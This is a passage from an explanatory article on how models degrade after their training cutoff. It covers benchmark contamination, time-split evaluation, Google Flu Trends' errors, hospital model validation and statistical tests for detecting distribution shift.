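The other problem is that later material leaked into the training data. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie gave the name of Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his New Deal laws. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used software to remove documents containing anachronisms, but some modern documents carry the wrong date, and old books can have modern introductions or footnotes.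 These leaks would make the 1930s and 1940s less surprising to the model than they should be. That could explain why the rise is so pronounced in the 1950s, and the true curve may climb sooner after 1930.

They did train a modern twin for a different comparison, using the same design and amount of computation but recent web text. The twin did better on standard tests of knowledge, as expected, since many of the questions concern things that did not exist in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap.

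The other half may have little to do with the age of the facts. Levine and colleagues suspect that it comes from the mix of subjects in the old text and from transcription errors. Text from 1930 exists only on paper, and conventional scanning software makes many mistakes. In a separate experiment, models trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, though simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. On tests of language understanding and arithmetic, talkie scored close to its twin. Some of its skills also carried over to tasks that did not exist in 1930. Given a few example programs in the programming language Python, models trained on pre-1931 text could occasionally write a correct new one, although never more than a single simple line or a small change to an example.

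### Google Flu Trends

Performance does not always decline gradually, and changes in the world also affect models other than language models. From 2008 to 2015, Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the percentage of doctor visits in the United States that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiles this percentage from doctors' reports, but its figures arrive with a delay, so a good estimate from searches could give earlier warning.

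Google's engineers chose 45 search queries from 50 million candidates by how well they matched 1,152 past data points on flu. With so many candidates, some will match by chance. Searches about high school basketball closely tracked the flu data because both peak in winter, and the engineers removed them by hand. In 2009 the model missed the first wave of the H1N1 flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. Google then revised the model and kept that version for four flu seasons.

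*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) calculated the system's errors in each season for the country and its ten health regions. The table gives the root mean squared errors, in percentage points of doctor visits. For comparison, it includes the error in the CDC's first figures, which are based on incomplete reports.

| Season | Version of the model | Error, Flu Trends | Error, first CDC figures |
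|---|---|---|---|
| 2009/10 | 2009 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 2010/11 | 2009 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 2011/12 | 2009 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 2012/13 | 2009 | 2.42 | 0.42 |
| 2013/14 | 2013 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 2014/15 | 2014 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

In the 2012/13 season, Flu Trends at one point estimated more than twice as many visits as the CDC, and *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* notes that it placed the peak three weeks late. Kandula and Shaman argue that Flu Trends' poor reputation is largely undeserved. Earlier critics compared it with the CDC's final figures without allowing for the errors in the CDC's initial figures, the only ones available at the time. Google's estimates also came out at least a week sooner. But even excluding the worst season, Flu Trends' mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's initial figures.

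The overestimates began before the worst season. From August 2011 to September 2013, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Heavy news coverage of flu may have led healthy people to search for it in early 2013, but it does not explain an error that had lasted since 2011. Google's changes to its search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 the company reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both features could produce more flu-related searches from the same number of sick people. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely followed the model's errors, though this does not prove that the new features caused the errors.

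If this explanation is right, Flu Trends underwent a concept shift, because the same volume of searches came to indicate less flu. Its errors in the first three seasons were not useful for predicting the error in 2012/13. They rose and then fell, and extrapolating from them would have given an error of perhaps 0.6 or 0.7 points, about a quarter of the actual one.

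## How should a model be tested on data from after its cutoff?

A model's early errors may not predict its later ones, as happened with Google Flu Trends in its worst season. The safest way to learn how a model handles later cases is therefore to collect some and test it on them, using a time split.

### Setting up a time split

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the latest date from which the model could have learned anything.
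2. Leave a margin after that date.
3. Collect dated cases from after the margin, by a rule that does not depend on how they turned out.
4. Use the same task, instructions and scoring as for the earlier cases.
5. Report the score for each period separately, with the number of cases and refusals.

For GPT-4, the stated cutoff of September 2021 would be a poor date from which to count events as unseen, because ChatGPT could date Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began five months later. The release date of March 2023 is safer, but using it means that no question about the first year of the war counts as unseen. Leaving a margin after the chosen date excludes events that people had already announced or that were well under way.

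The third step is easy to get wrong. Suppose that in 2023 a tester goes through questions people asked in 2021 and keeps those whose answers are now known. "Will Russia launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine before 2030?" would qualify, but only because the answer is yes. Without an invasion, the question would still have been open in 2023 and the tester would have left it out. A model could therefore infer the answer from how testers choose questions, without any information about Ukraine. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting test and 10% in another had this flaw. It recommends keeping only questions whose answers would be known by the time of the test, whatever they turned out to be.

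A random split of the same material makes a much easier test. If a developer shuffles the news of 2021 and 2022 and holds back a tenth for testing, the training set still contains thousands of reports on the invasion. The model can then use articles from March 2022 to answer test questions from February.

### Contamination in a coding benchmark

A random split also hides contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. Programming contests are useful for detecting it because every problem has a publication date and a computer can check the solutions. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems published between May 2023 and May 2024 on three contest sites, mainly LeetCode and AtCoder. The researchers gave 52 models ten attempts at each problem and counted an attempt as correct only if the program passed every test. Each problem had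 17 tests on average. For models without a published cutoff, the researchers used the release date instead.

DeepSeek released its 33-billion-parameter model in September 2023. Before post-training, the model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. Monthly scores are noisy because LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop. GPT-4o's score fell on problems from November 2023 onwards, just after its stated cutoff. Mistral's Codestral solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

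The most likely explanation for the drops in LeetCode scores is that some developers' training data included LeetCode problems with their solutions. If LeetCode had made its contests harder, every model should have done worse from the same month. But scores for DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o fell at different times, each close to the model's own cutoff or release, and several other models showed no marked fall. Scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly steady.

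In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) looked for contamination another way, testing GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both had a September 2021 cutoff. They counted how often problems from the contest site Codeforces and the puzzle site Project Euler appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code. They then related the models' success on each problem to this count, the problem's difficulty, and whether it came out after the cutoff. The models did better on problems that appeared more often on GitHub, but only if the problems dated from before the cutoff. If popular problems were simply easier in ways the difficulty ratings missed, the same relation should have held for problems released after the cutoff.

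Contamination can also vary within what looks like one skill. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on programming tasks with known dates in four languages. Its success rate fell from 52.0% before the cutoff to 32.8% after it in Java, and from 35.8% to 21.6% in Scala. In OCaml and Haskell, the rate was low throughout and changed little. The study attributes this to how little OCaml and Haskell code exists for a model to memorize. The low initial rates may also have left little room for a drop.

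A model doesn't have to remember an answer fully to benefit from it. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), Zhang and Stadie consider a forecaster whose probability moves a fraction w of the way from an honest forecast p towards the actual outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The squared error becomes

$$(1-w)^2\,(p-y)^2$$

For example, someone without later knowledge might have given a full-scale war in Ukraine a probability of 20%, for a squared error of 0.64. A faint memory that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 60%, cuts the error by three quarters, to 0.16. Leaked information reduces the error most for surprising events, because forecasts of unsurprising ones are already close to the outcome without it.

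### Rewording the questions

If a model has memorized a problem's wording, changing the wording should remove some of its advantage. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had both done worse on later problems in the original wording, but neither showed a clear decline on later problems in the rewritten version. This is further evidence against the idea that the later problems were harder, since a harder solution would still be harder after the problem was reworded.

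The result also means that a steady score does not rule out contamination. Zhang and colleagues took 40 scientific papers known to be in the training data of OLMo2-7B, an open model. They made two questions from each paper, one by blanking out words in the abstract and one by having a language model compose a question from the paper's content. They then estimated which documents in a sample of 10,000 had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the composed ones. A test made of composed questions could therefore show no drop in score at the cutoff even if the model had trained on every source.

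Rewording questions helps less when the answers depend on recent events. On dated questions from Wikipedia's record of current events, it shrank GPT-4o-mini's drop after the cutoff only from 7.6 to 5.0 points, though it turned GPT-4's one-point drop into a rise. Solving a contest problem from 2024 takes few facts from that year, but a model can't work out the date of an invasion from text written before it, however the question is phrased.

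### Are the later questions harder?

Later questions are sometimes easier. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 1,643 composed questions about mathematics and physics papers, and scores averaged 2.2 points higher for papers from after the models' cutoffs. They suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial ones, which make easier questions.

As in Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment, a second model can help to separate difficulty from the effect of the cutoff. The tester gives both sets of questions to a newer model whose training data cover both periods. Suppose the scores are as follows:

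| Model | Questions from before the old cutoff | Questions from after it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Newer model | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

The newer model had no cutoff between the two periods, so its fall of 10 points estimates how much harder the later questions are. Subtracting it gives the part of the old model's fall that is due to the cutoff:

$$(80-50)-(85-75)=20\text{ points}$$

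Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. The two models don't have to be equally accurate, because the calculation compares only the changes in their error rates. But the added difficulty has to affect both models equally, which could mean by the same number of percentage points or by the same factor. If harder questions multiply every model's error rate by the same factor, the newer model's increase from 15% to 25% implies an increase from 20% to 33% for the old one. The cutoff then accounts for about 17 points. With 400 questions in each period, the margin of sampling error would be about 8 points either way if the four scores were independent. The margin is usually smaller, because both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones.

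The 20 points also combine two effects. The old model may have memorized answers to the earlier questions, so its 80% overstated its skill. It may also lack facts from the later period, which would mean the 80% was fair for the earlier period but is now out of date. The first effect probably dominates on contest problems, and the second on news questions.

A badly chosen comparison model can distort the estimate. If the newer model scored 5% in both periods, it would have almost no room to fall, and a tester would wrongly attribute all 30 points to the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie saw a similar problem when they tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 for leaked answers. They found no significant leak when they compared it with GPT-5, which they had chosen beforehand because its scores changed over time in much the same way as Qwen3.5's. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the estimate rose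 to a misleading 0.055 on their squared-error scale.

Zhang and Stadie also showed that a decline in a single model's performance over time does not prove contamination. They gave five leading models forecasting questions whose answers became known only after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorized them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to legitimate knowledge, since a model knows more about the state of the world shortly after its cutoff than a year later.

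The case for contamination is stronger if a model's score drops suddenly at its own cutoff and at no other date. Zhang and Stadie looked for such drops in an enlarged LiveCodeBench, using models with 2025 cutoffs for comparison. Relative to those models' scores, GPT-4o's score fell by 9.0 points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither score fell significantly at any of the five other dates tested.

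To check the method, they trained two copies of one model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes of the test questions. The method found a drop of 0.052 at the cutoff in the copy that had seen the outcomes, but the true benefit of seeing them was about 0.024 per question. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", and this copy had learned to favor "no", which made it do worse on later questions and enlarged the drop. A drop at the cutoff is good evidence of a leak but may overstate how much the leak raised the earlier scores.

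### How well do old scores predict new ones?

A benchmark that covers many years, even an uncontaminated one, usually reports a single average score. Thomas and colleagues tested whether such averages predict a model's next scores. They used 13 open models and also ran six of them in a mode that reasons at length before answering, which made 19 configurations. The 12 dated datasets covered tasks such as classifying patents, matching court cases to the precedents they cite, and rating the severity of software flaws.

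They first predicted each period's score from a single earlier score. The error grew with the age of the earlier score, and large errors grew fastest. They then compared three predictions of the next score: the average of all past scores, the latest score alone, and the output of Chronos-2, a model trained to forecast series of numbers. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

| Prediction | 12 datasets, yearly | 12 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
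|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Using the latest score instead of the average reduced the error by 35.1% for yearly predictions, 19.8% for monthly ones and 45.1% on LiveCodeBench. A steady trend would produce this kind of result. If a score changes by b points a year and the tester has n yearly scores, the errors in predicting the next one are

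$$\text{latest score: } |b|\qquad\qquad \text{average: } \frac{n+1}{2}\,|b|$$

If scores have fallen by one point a year for ten years, their average is 5.5 points too high as a forecast of next year's score, while the latest score is only one point too high. But random errors partly cancel out in an average. This matters more for monthly scores than for yearly ones, because a month has fewer test cases, and it may be why methods that combine recent scores did better than the latest score alone on the monthly data.

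On the 12 datasets, the gain is only about one point a year. Most of those test cases are also older than the models' cutoffs, so the scores changed mainly because the material changed. LiveCodeBench has much larger changes, and contamination of its early months could explain some of them. Thomas and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only months after each model's cutoff, both to make the predictions and to test them. The latest score still had a 39.0% smaller error than the average, so recent results evidently predict better even when no model has seen the problems.

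### Do rankings survive when scores fall?

Someone who has to choose between models needs to know which will do best, and may not care about the exact scores. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, gives reasons for optimism. He and his collaborators wrote new test sets for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, using passages from other sources. Every type of model they tried did worse on the new passages, but the scores followed a line:

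$$\text{new score}\approx a+b\times\text{old score}$$

If b is positive and every model lies exactly on the line, the best model on the old test is also the best on the new one. A larger study covered more than 100,000 models, mostly for recognising images, and 60 kinds of shift. In most cases, the same pattern held across different designs, training methods and amounts of data. Miller concludes that individual scores are unreliable but that the ranking of models often stays the same. Yadav and Bottou had found much the same for MNIST.

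Thomas and colleagues found less reassuring results. Their most extreme case was a dataset in which models sort scientific preprints into 172 subjects by title. Ranking the 19 models by average past score would have selected Llama-3.1-70B in each of 11 years, although Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode was the best model in ten of them. Qwen had overtaken Llama early on, but the average still gave full weight to earlier years. Across all the datasets, methods that took account of dates roughly halved the number of yearly choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

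The two sets of findings are more compatible than they look. Thomas and colleagues split each prediction error into a part common to all 19 models and a part specific to one. If every model scores five points lower because next month's questions are harder, every prediction is five points too high and the ranking stays the same. Much of the error was common to all the models, as Miller's lines would suggest. On monthly data, removing the common part cut the latest score's advantage over the average from 19.8% to 3.3%. The latest month's score predicted the scores better than the average did, but it was slightly worse for choosing a model.

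An old ranking is most trustworthy when the gaps between models are wide and their training data end at about the same time. Miller's models ranged from poor to excellent, so a few points of scatter around the line would rarely reverse two of them. Buyers usually choose among a few good models with similar scores, where the same scatter can easily change the order. The passage of time also affects models with different cutoffs unequally. Suppose a third model in the worked example has the old cutoff and scores 88% on the early questions, three points more than the newer model. If it loses 30 points like the other old model, it falls to 58%, 17 points behind the newer one.

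A test can rank models wrongly even when the data hasn't shifted. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) compared two simple methods for predicting California house prices. Over the whole state, one had a typical error of about $200,000 and the other $74,000. But when they drew samples of 2,000 districts and compared the methods by cross-validation, the one with the larger statewide error won about 75% of the time, probably because it makes enormous errors in a few unusual districts that most samples miss. They recommend that testers decide in advance which population they want to describe, how they will collect the data, what they will measure and how they will combine the results. If the test data is split by time, the definition of the population has to specify a period.

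### Testing again in each place

A hospital that buys a prediction model usually relies on an external validation, a test on patients from outside the places where the developers got their data. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that passing one such test is not enough, because the result applies to one population, in one facility, during one period. Its main example is Epic's sepsis model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83, based on data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who does not, so guessing gives 0.5.) Later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic has since said it will fit its new version to each hospital's own patients.

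Some models depend on how a hospital works as well as on its patients' biology. For example, a model might use the time doctors order a blood test, which reflects local routine. Youssef and colleagues say nobody can guarantee that such a model will work in other places or later years. They would want an explanation if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

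One proposed alternative is "recurring local validation", in which each hospital first tests the model on its own past records and then runs it in "silent mode", recording its predictions without showing them to staff. Silent mode is especially useful for testing a sepsis warning, because doctors who saw a correct warning might prevent the sepsis, which would make the warning look wrong. The hospital then repeats the checks for as long as it uses the model.

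Testing is difficult in practice when a hospital has few cases. If a small hospital sees 50 cases of sepsis in a test period and the model detects 60% of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so only a large decline would be noticeable. A large study elsewhere can rule out a bad model before hundreds of hospitals each spend months testing it, so Youssef and colleagues seem to go too far when they suggest that external validation may be unnecessary.

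There is also no natural interval for repeating the test. In the experiments of Thomas and colleagues, old scores became less accurate gradually, month by month, and did not suddenly stop being useful at any particular age. How often to test again depends on how fast scores have changed in that field and how large an error the user can tolerate.

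## How can one test whether new data differ from the training data?

Scoring a model on later cases requires the right answers, which may take months to arrive. The inputs are available as soon as people use the model, so a developer can compare them with older inputs without waiting. The usual tool is a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution.

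### False alarms and power

The null hypothesis is that the old sample's distribution P and the new sample's distribution Q are the same. The tester reduces the two samples to a single number, the statistic, which tends to grow with the difference between them. Even two samples from the same distribution differ a little by chance, so the tester works out how large the statistic would get by chance alone and rejects the null hypothesis if the observed value is above a threshold. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if P equals Q.

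A test can reject the null hypothesis when P equals Q (a false alarm) or fail to reject it when they differ. The tester chooses the false-alarm rate, usually 5%, and that sets the threshold for rejection. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference. The tester can't set it directly, because it depends on the number of cases and on how P and Q differ.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) shows that no test can guarantee high power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how the two distributions differ. Suppose a test compares 500 training cases from a distribution P with 500 new cases from a distribution Q. Suppose also that Q was made by drawing 250,000 cases from P and giving each a probability of 1/250,000. Q differs from P, but 500 draws from Q will more often than not include no case twice. Such a sample looks exactly like one from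 P, so no test can tell them apart. A result of "no shift detected" therefore means little until the tester has worked out what size and kind of shift the test could have detected.

### Comparing one variable

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a single numerical variable, such as the length of a question. Let F_old(z) be the share of old cases with a value of z or less, and F_new(z) the same share for the n′ new cases. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any z, and the test rejects the null hypothesis if

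$$D=\max_z\big|F_{\text{old}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)\big|\;>\;c(\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{n+n'}{n\,n'}},\qquad c(\alpha)=\sqrt{-\tfrac12\ln(\alpha/2)}$$

Here n is the number of old cases and α is the false-alarm rate. When α is 5%, c is 1.358. With 500 old and 500 new cases, the threshold is therefore 1.358 × √0.004, or about 0.086. If 40% of the old questions but 50% of the new ones have 12 words or fewer, the gap is at least 0.10, which exceeds the threshold, so the test indicates a shift.

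Real data usually have many variables. With 20 independent variables, each tested at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each variable is then tested at 0.25%, which raises c to 1.83 and the threshold to 0.116, so the gap of 0.10 in question length no longer counts as a shift. Lowering the threshold back to 0.086 would require about 900 cases in each sample. The correction is valid however the variables depend on one another, but it is stricter than necessary if they are closely related.

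*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) points out that testing each variable separately also misses changes in how variables relate to each other. Suppose 10% of questions mention Ukraine and 10% mention travel, both before and after some date, but the share that mention both rises from 1% to 5%. Separate tests would miss this because neither variable has changed on its own. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is also weak at the extremes, because a change among the longest 1% of questions can shift the cumulative shares by at most about 0.01. Dolin and colleagues recommend the related Anderson–Darling test when rare events matter most.

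For categories, such as topics, the usual choice is Pearson's chi-squared test. It compares the observed count O in each category and sample with the count E that one would expect if both samples had the same mix:

$$X^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E},\qquad E=\frac{\text{sample size}\times\text{category total}}{\text{number of cases in both samples}}$$

Suppose 50 of 500 old questions and 70 of 500 new ones concern a conflict. The expected count is 60 in each sample, and X² is 3.79, just below the 5% threshold of 3.84. A rise from 10% to 14% is therefore about the smallest detectable with samples of this size. A rise to 40%, as in the earlier example of a war, gives an X² of 120. The threshold rises with the number of categories and is 30.1 for 20 categories.

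### Comparing many variables at once

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole cases with one another, so it can pick up changes in how variables combine. It relies on a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two cases. A common kernel is

$$k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/\sigma}$$

which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they move apart. With old cases x₁ to xₙ and new cases x′₁ to x′ₘ, Gretton and colleagues estimate the squared discrepancy as

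$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(x'_i,x'_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x'_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity between two old cases, and the second is the average similarity between two new cases. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between an old case and a new one. If those averages are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.45, the estimate is 0.50 + 0.48 − 0.90 = 0.08. If P equals Q, all three averages should be about the same, and the estimate should be close to zero.

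The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. With the kernel above, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. A kernel built from polynomials of degree two cannot separate distributions that share their means, variances and correlations, even if their shapes are very different. The width σ also matters, because every case resembles only itself when σ is tiny and all cases look alike when it is huge. Testers often set σ from the median distance between cases. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) warns that values from different kernels are not comparable, so a figure such as 0.08 cannot be interpreted without knowing the kernel.

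Testers generally find the threshold by shuffling the data. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) describes the procedure, in which testers pool the two samples, shuffle them, split them again into two sets, compute the MMD, and repeat this many times. If P equals Q, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the MMD of the real split should resemble those of the shuffled splits. The threshold is the value that only 5% of the shuffled MMDs exceed. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that this keeps the false-alarm rate at its chosen level for any sample size, provided the cases are exchangeable.

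The drawback is that this test requires a lot of computation. Ten thousand old and ten thousand new cases make about 200 million pairs, and the test must sum their similarities again after each shuffle. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) presents a version without shuffling that runs hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about √2 in power.

MMD also works on data other than lists of numbers, as long as the similarity between two items can be defined. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) applies it to rankings of competing methods. The paper defines a study's external validity as the probability that the MMD between the results of two independent repetitions is below a chosen tolerance.

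### Training a classifier to tell old from new

Another approach is to test whether a machine learning model can tell old cases from new ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label every old case 0 and every new case 1, shuffle them together, and hold some back. They train a classifier on the rest to predict the label, then measure its accuracy on the held-out cases. If P equals Q, the classifier can't do better than chance, so its accuracy should be near 50%. For a large number of held-out cases, n, half of them old, chance accuracy approximately follows a normal distribution with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n).

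Suppose a classifier is right on 56% of 1,000 held-out cases. The standard error under the null hypothesis is √(1/4,000), or 1.58 percentage points, so the result is 3.8 standard errors above chance. A result at least this high would occur by chance about once in 14,000 attempts. The share of cases that the classifier labels "new" is 12 percentage points higher in the new data than in the old data, because accuracy exceeds 50% by half of that difference.

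For a classifier whose true accuracy is ½ + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate power as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}-\tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε at 0.06 and α at 5%, the power is 98% for 1,000 held-out cases but only 33% for 100. Holding back more cases leaves fewer for training, which may lower ε, so the tester has to compromise.

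Reading the cases the classifier was most confident about can also show where the samples differ, and the difference may be trivial. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried to tell real photographs from computer-generated ones, and every test they ran on the raw pixels succeeded almost perfectly, however good the pictures looked. The generated pictures contained a faint checkerboard pattern. They got more useful results by first passing the pictures through a network trained on natural images. A classifier for old and new text could similarly rely on a trivial difference, such as a later date in the new files or a different kind of quotation mark.

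### Testing the model's own outputs

A deployed model already reduces each input to a prediction, so a tester can look for a shift by comparing its predictions on new data with its earlier ones. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* calls this black-box shift detection because it needs only the model's outputs. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a model, trained in August, that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. For months it finds pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, but in the last week of data in January it finds it in 5%. Since the model is the same, the increase must come from a change in the X-rays.

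Under label shift, the outputs reveal more than that. In the earlier flu example, 80% of flu patients and 10% of others had both a fever and a cough. If a model flags everyone with both symptoms, and a share q of patients has flu, the share it flags is

$$0.8\,q+0.1\,(1-q)=0.1+0.7\,q$$

When 2% of patients have flu, the model flags 11.4% of them all, and when 20% do, it flags 24%. A clinic where the model flags 24% can therefore solve for q, the share with flu, and get 20% without testing anybody. This works even though most of the patients flagged in the 2% case do not have flu. The share flagged stays the same only if q does. With more than two outcomes, the same holds if every outcome in the new data also occurs in the old data and the model's confusion matrix, the table of how often it gives each answer for each true outcome, is invertible. The matrix is not invertible if, for example,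 the model cannot tell two diseases apart.

Without label shift, a change in a model's outputs still shows that the inputs changed, but unchanged outputs are only weak evidence that the inputs stayed the same, because a model gives the same output for many inputs. For example, a model that sorts questions by region would put questions about both the 2014 war and the 2022 war under "Ukraine", so its outputs would stay the same if one kind replaced the other.

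### *Failing Loudly*

In an early study, *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on images. They reduced each image to a few numbers, then ran a two-sample test on those numbers. They used the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object. The tests compared validation images, held back from training, with between 10 and 10,000 altered test images.

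Some alterations changed the pictures, by adding noise, by rotating, moving and enlarging them, or by making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. Others removed some or all of the images in one category, and a few combined both. Most came in several strengths and affected 10%, 50% or all of the images concerned. The table gives the share of shifts that five of the methods detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%, by the number of test images:

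| What the test compared, and how | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities for each category, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Model's single chosen category, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Images compressed by an untrained network, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

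Testing the model's own output probabilities worked best overall. It worked much better than testing the predicted categories, presumably because a model's confidence can fall without changing the category it predicts. The researchers were surprised that separate tests with the Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD. The classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer, as one would expect, since it uses half its data for training.

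The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of method. Using the output probabilities, the researchers detected 54% of the large shifts with only 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of the small ones. Although this method was designed for label shift, it had difficulty detecting the removal of images from a single category, probably because the removal affects at most a tenth of the data. These averages depend on the mix of shifts the researchers invented, so they are a better guide to how the methods rank than to the chance of detecting a real shift.

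*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) uses the network's internal activity to test for shift. It records the average pattern of activity for each category in the training data, then measures how far each input's pattern is from each average. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on these distances detected covariate shifts better than tests on the output probabilities, often by a wide margin. The researchers expected little improvement for label shifts, since the outputs already summarise the network's information about the label, and they found little.

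In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) use the old sample to calculate in advance how often the model's confidence should exceed certain levels, and raise an alarm if it does so less often on a batch of new inputs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this matched or beat the earlier methods and took about 100,000 times less computation, because it doesn't process the old sample again. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the output probabilities also worked well there, so the result of *Failing Loudly* was not limited to small images. But both later studies also used images, and Rabanser and colleagues had left language as an open question.

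### Applying the tests to text

To use these tests on text, the tester must first turn the text into numbers or categories. The simplest way is to compare the share of old and new documents that contain each word, using a chi-squared test and correcting for the number of words tested. Counting documents is better than counting occurrences, because the test assumes that each count is separate evidence and one article may repeat "Novichok" twenty times. The tester can compare topics similarly by sorting both samples with the same rule, including a category for "other", and comparing the counts.

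An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes for a text, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. MMD and the classifier test can use embeddings directly. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can be applied to each number separately. But with 500 old and 500 new texts, the Bonferroni correction for an embedding of 768 numbers raises the test's threshold from 0.086 to 0.144.

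Each representation misses some changes. Word counts reveal a new name once enough people use it, but they miss a new meaning for an old word, such as "Iota" when it became the name of a hurricane. An embedding may register that change from the surrounding words, but an embedding model trained before the war may not give the name of a new weapon a useful position. Topics are the easiest to interpret, but they hide any change within a topic. Since the tests cost less than collecting fresh answers, it makes sense to run more than one and correct for the number of tests.

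Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested their classifier on articles from a machine learning conference. With between 138 and 394 held-out articles and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected the difference between subjects such as deep learning and Bayesian inference in practically all of 500 trials. The full MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair of subjects. Word stems such as "inequ", "norm" and "hilbert" most distinguished articles on learning theory, while "markov" and "carlo" distinguished those on Bayesian inference. However, academic fields with separate vocabularies are easy to tell apart, and questions from the same users in two different months would usually differ less.

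A war is an exception. In the earlier worked example, questions about the conflict rose from 10% to 40% of the total. Even a classifier that used only whether a question was about the conflict would be right 65% of the time, because it would correctly label 90% of the old questions and 40% of the new ones. With 1,000 held-out questions, that accuracy is more than nine standard errors above chance.

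### What to use as the old sample

Outsiders cannot compare new data with the training data of most large language models, because the developers keep those data secret. They can still detect change by comparing two samples from different periods. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* points out that a deployed model can serve as the detector even if its training data are old and have little to do with either sample. A user's best reference is a dated random sample of their own requests from a period when they checked the model's answers. They can then test whether new requests still resemble those on which they measured the model's performance.

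Training data would often be the wrong baseline even if they were public. A language model trains mostly on web pages, but people send it questions and instructions, so any reasonable test would find a difference on the first day of use, before anything had changed. Models also tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so a test on their outputs could falsely indicate a shift. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this by comparing new images with validation images.

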